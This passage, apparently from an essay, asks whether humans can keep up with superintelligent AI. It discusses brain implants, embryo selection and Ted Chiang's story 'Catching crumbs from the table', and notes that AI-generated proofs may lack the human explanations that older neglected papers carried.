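People might keep up for longer if technology improved their minds, but today's devices do not do this. In 2023 two American research teams reported that brain implants had let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. These implants carry words out of the brain, and do not help anyone learn or hold more ideas at once.

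Genetic selection would be slow even if it worked well. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and his colleagues estimated that choosing among embryos by their genetic scores would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. More accurate scores could increase the gain, but the children would still need more than 20 years to become researchers, and AI systems could improve many times before then.

A superintelligence might invent a far better way for people to learn. Whether that counted as humans keeping up would depend on how many people could use it and how much it changed them. If only some people could use it, everyone else would fall behind them as well as the machines.

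Ted Chiang's very short story *Catching crumbs from the table* (*Nature*, 2000) is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Gene therapy has produced "metahumans", who send their findings directly from brain to brain. The therapy works only on embryos, so ordinary adults cannot become metahumans. The journals print translations of these findings, which puzzle even the most brilliant humans.

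Some human scientists have given up. Others now interpret what the metahumans do. They decipher old metahuman papers, take apart metahuman devices to find out how they work, and monitor a giant particle collider under the Gobi Desert with a detector they don't understand either. Critics compare them to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could easily get steel tools from Europeans.

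In the story, the metahumans work too quickly for humans to keep up, and humans also lack the kind of brain the metahumans' language requires. The human interpreters would have better prospects if speed were the only problem. Even with both problems, they make progress, and experiments confirm one of their readings of a ten-year-old paper.

4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a blog post about the story, calls this world "oddly familiar". Scientists already spend much of their time working out what other scientists meant, and their understanding has always been selective. No mathematician has read all of mathematics, and most physicists learned relativity from textbooks rather than Einstein's papers. Weinreich points out that even before AI, people were producing mathematics faster than anyone could usefully absorb it, and that many good papers have never been cited. If people can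 choose which superhuman results to study, they could keep learning the ones they care about most, as they do now.

This is a good reply to the idea that a growing backlog would end human science, but the old backlog came with explanations that a new one may lack. A neglected paper from 1950 had an author who understood the result and tried to explain it to readers like herself. A mathematician who needs that result today can start from her explanation. With a neglected AI proof, the mathematician may have only the code and could be the first person to try to understand it.
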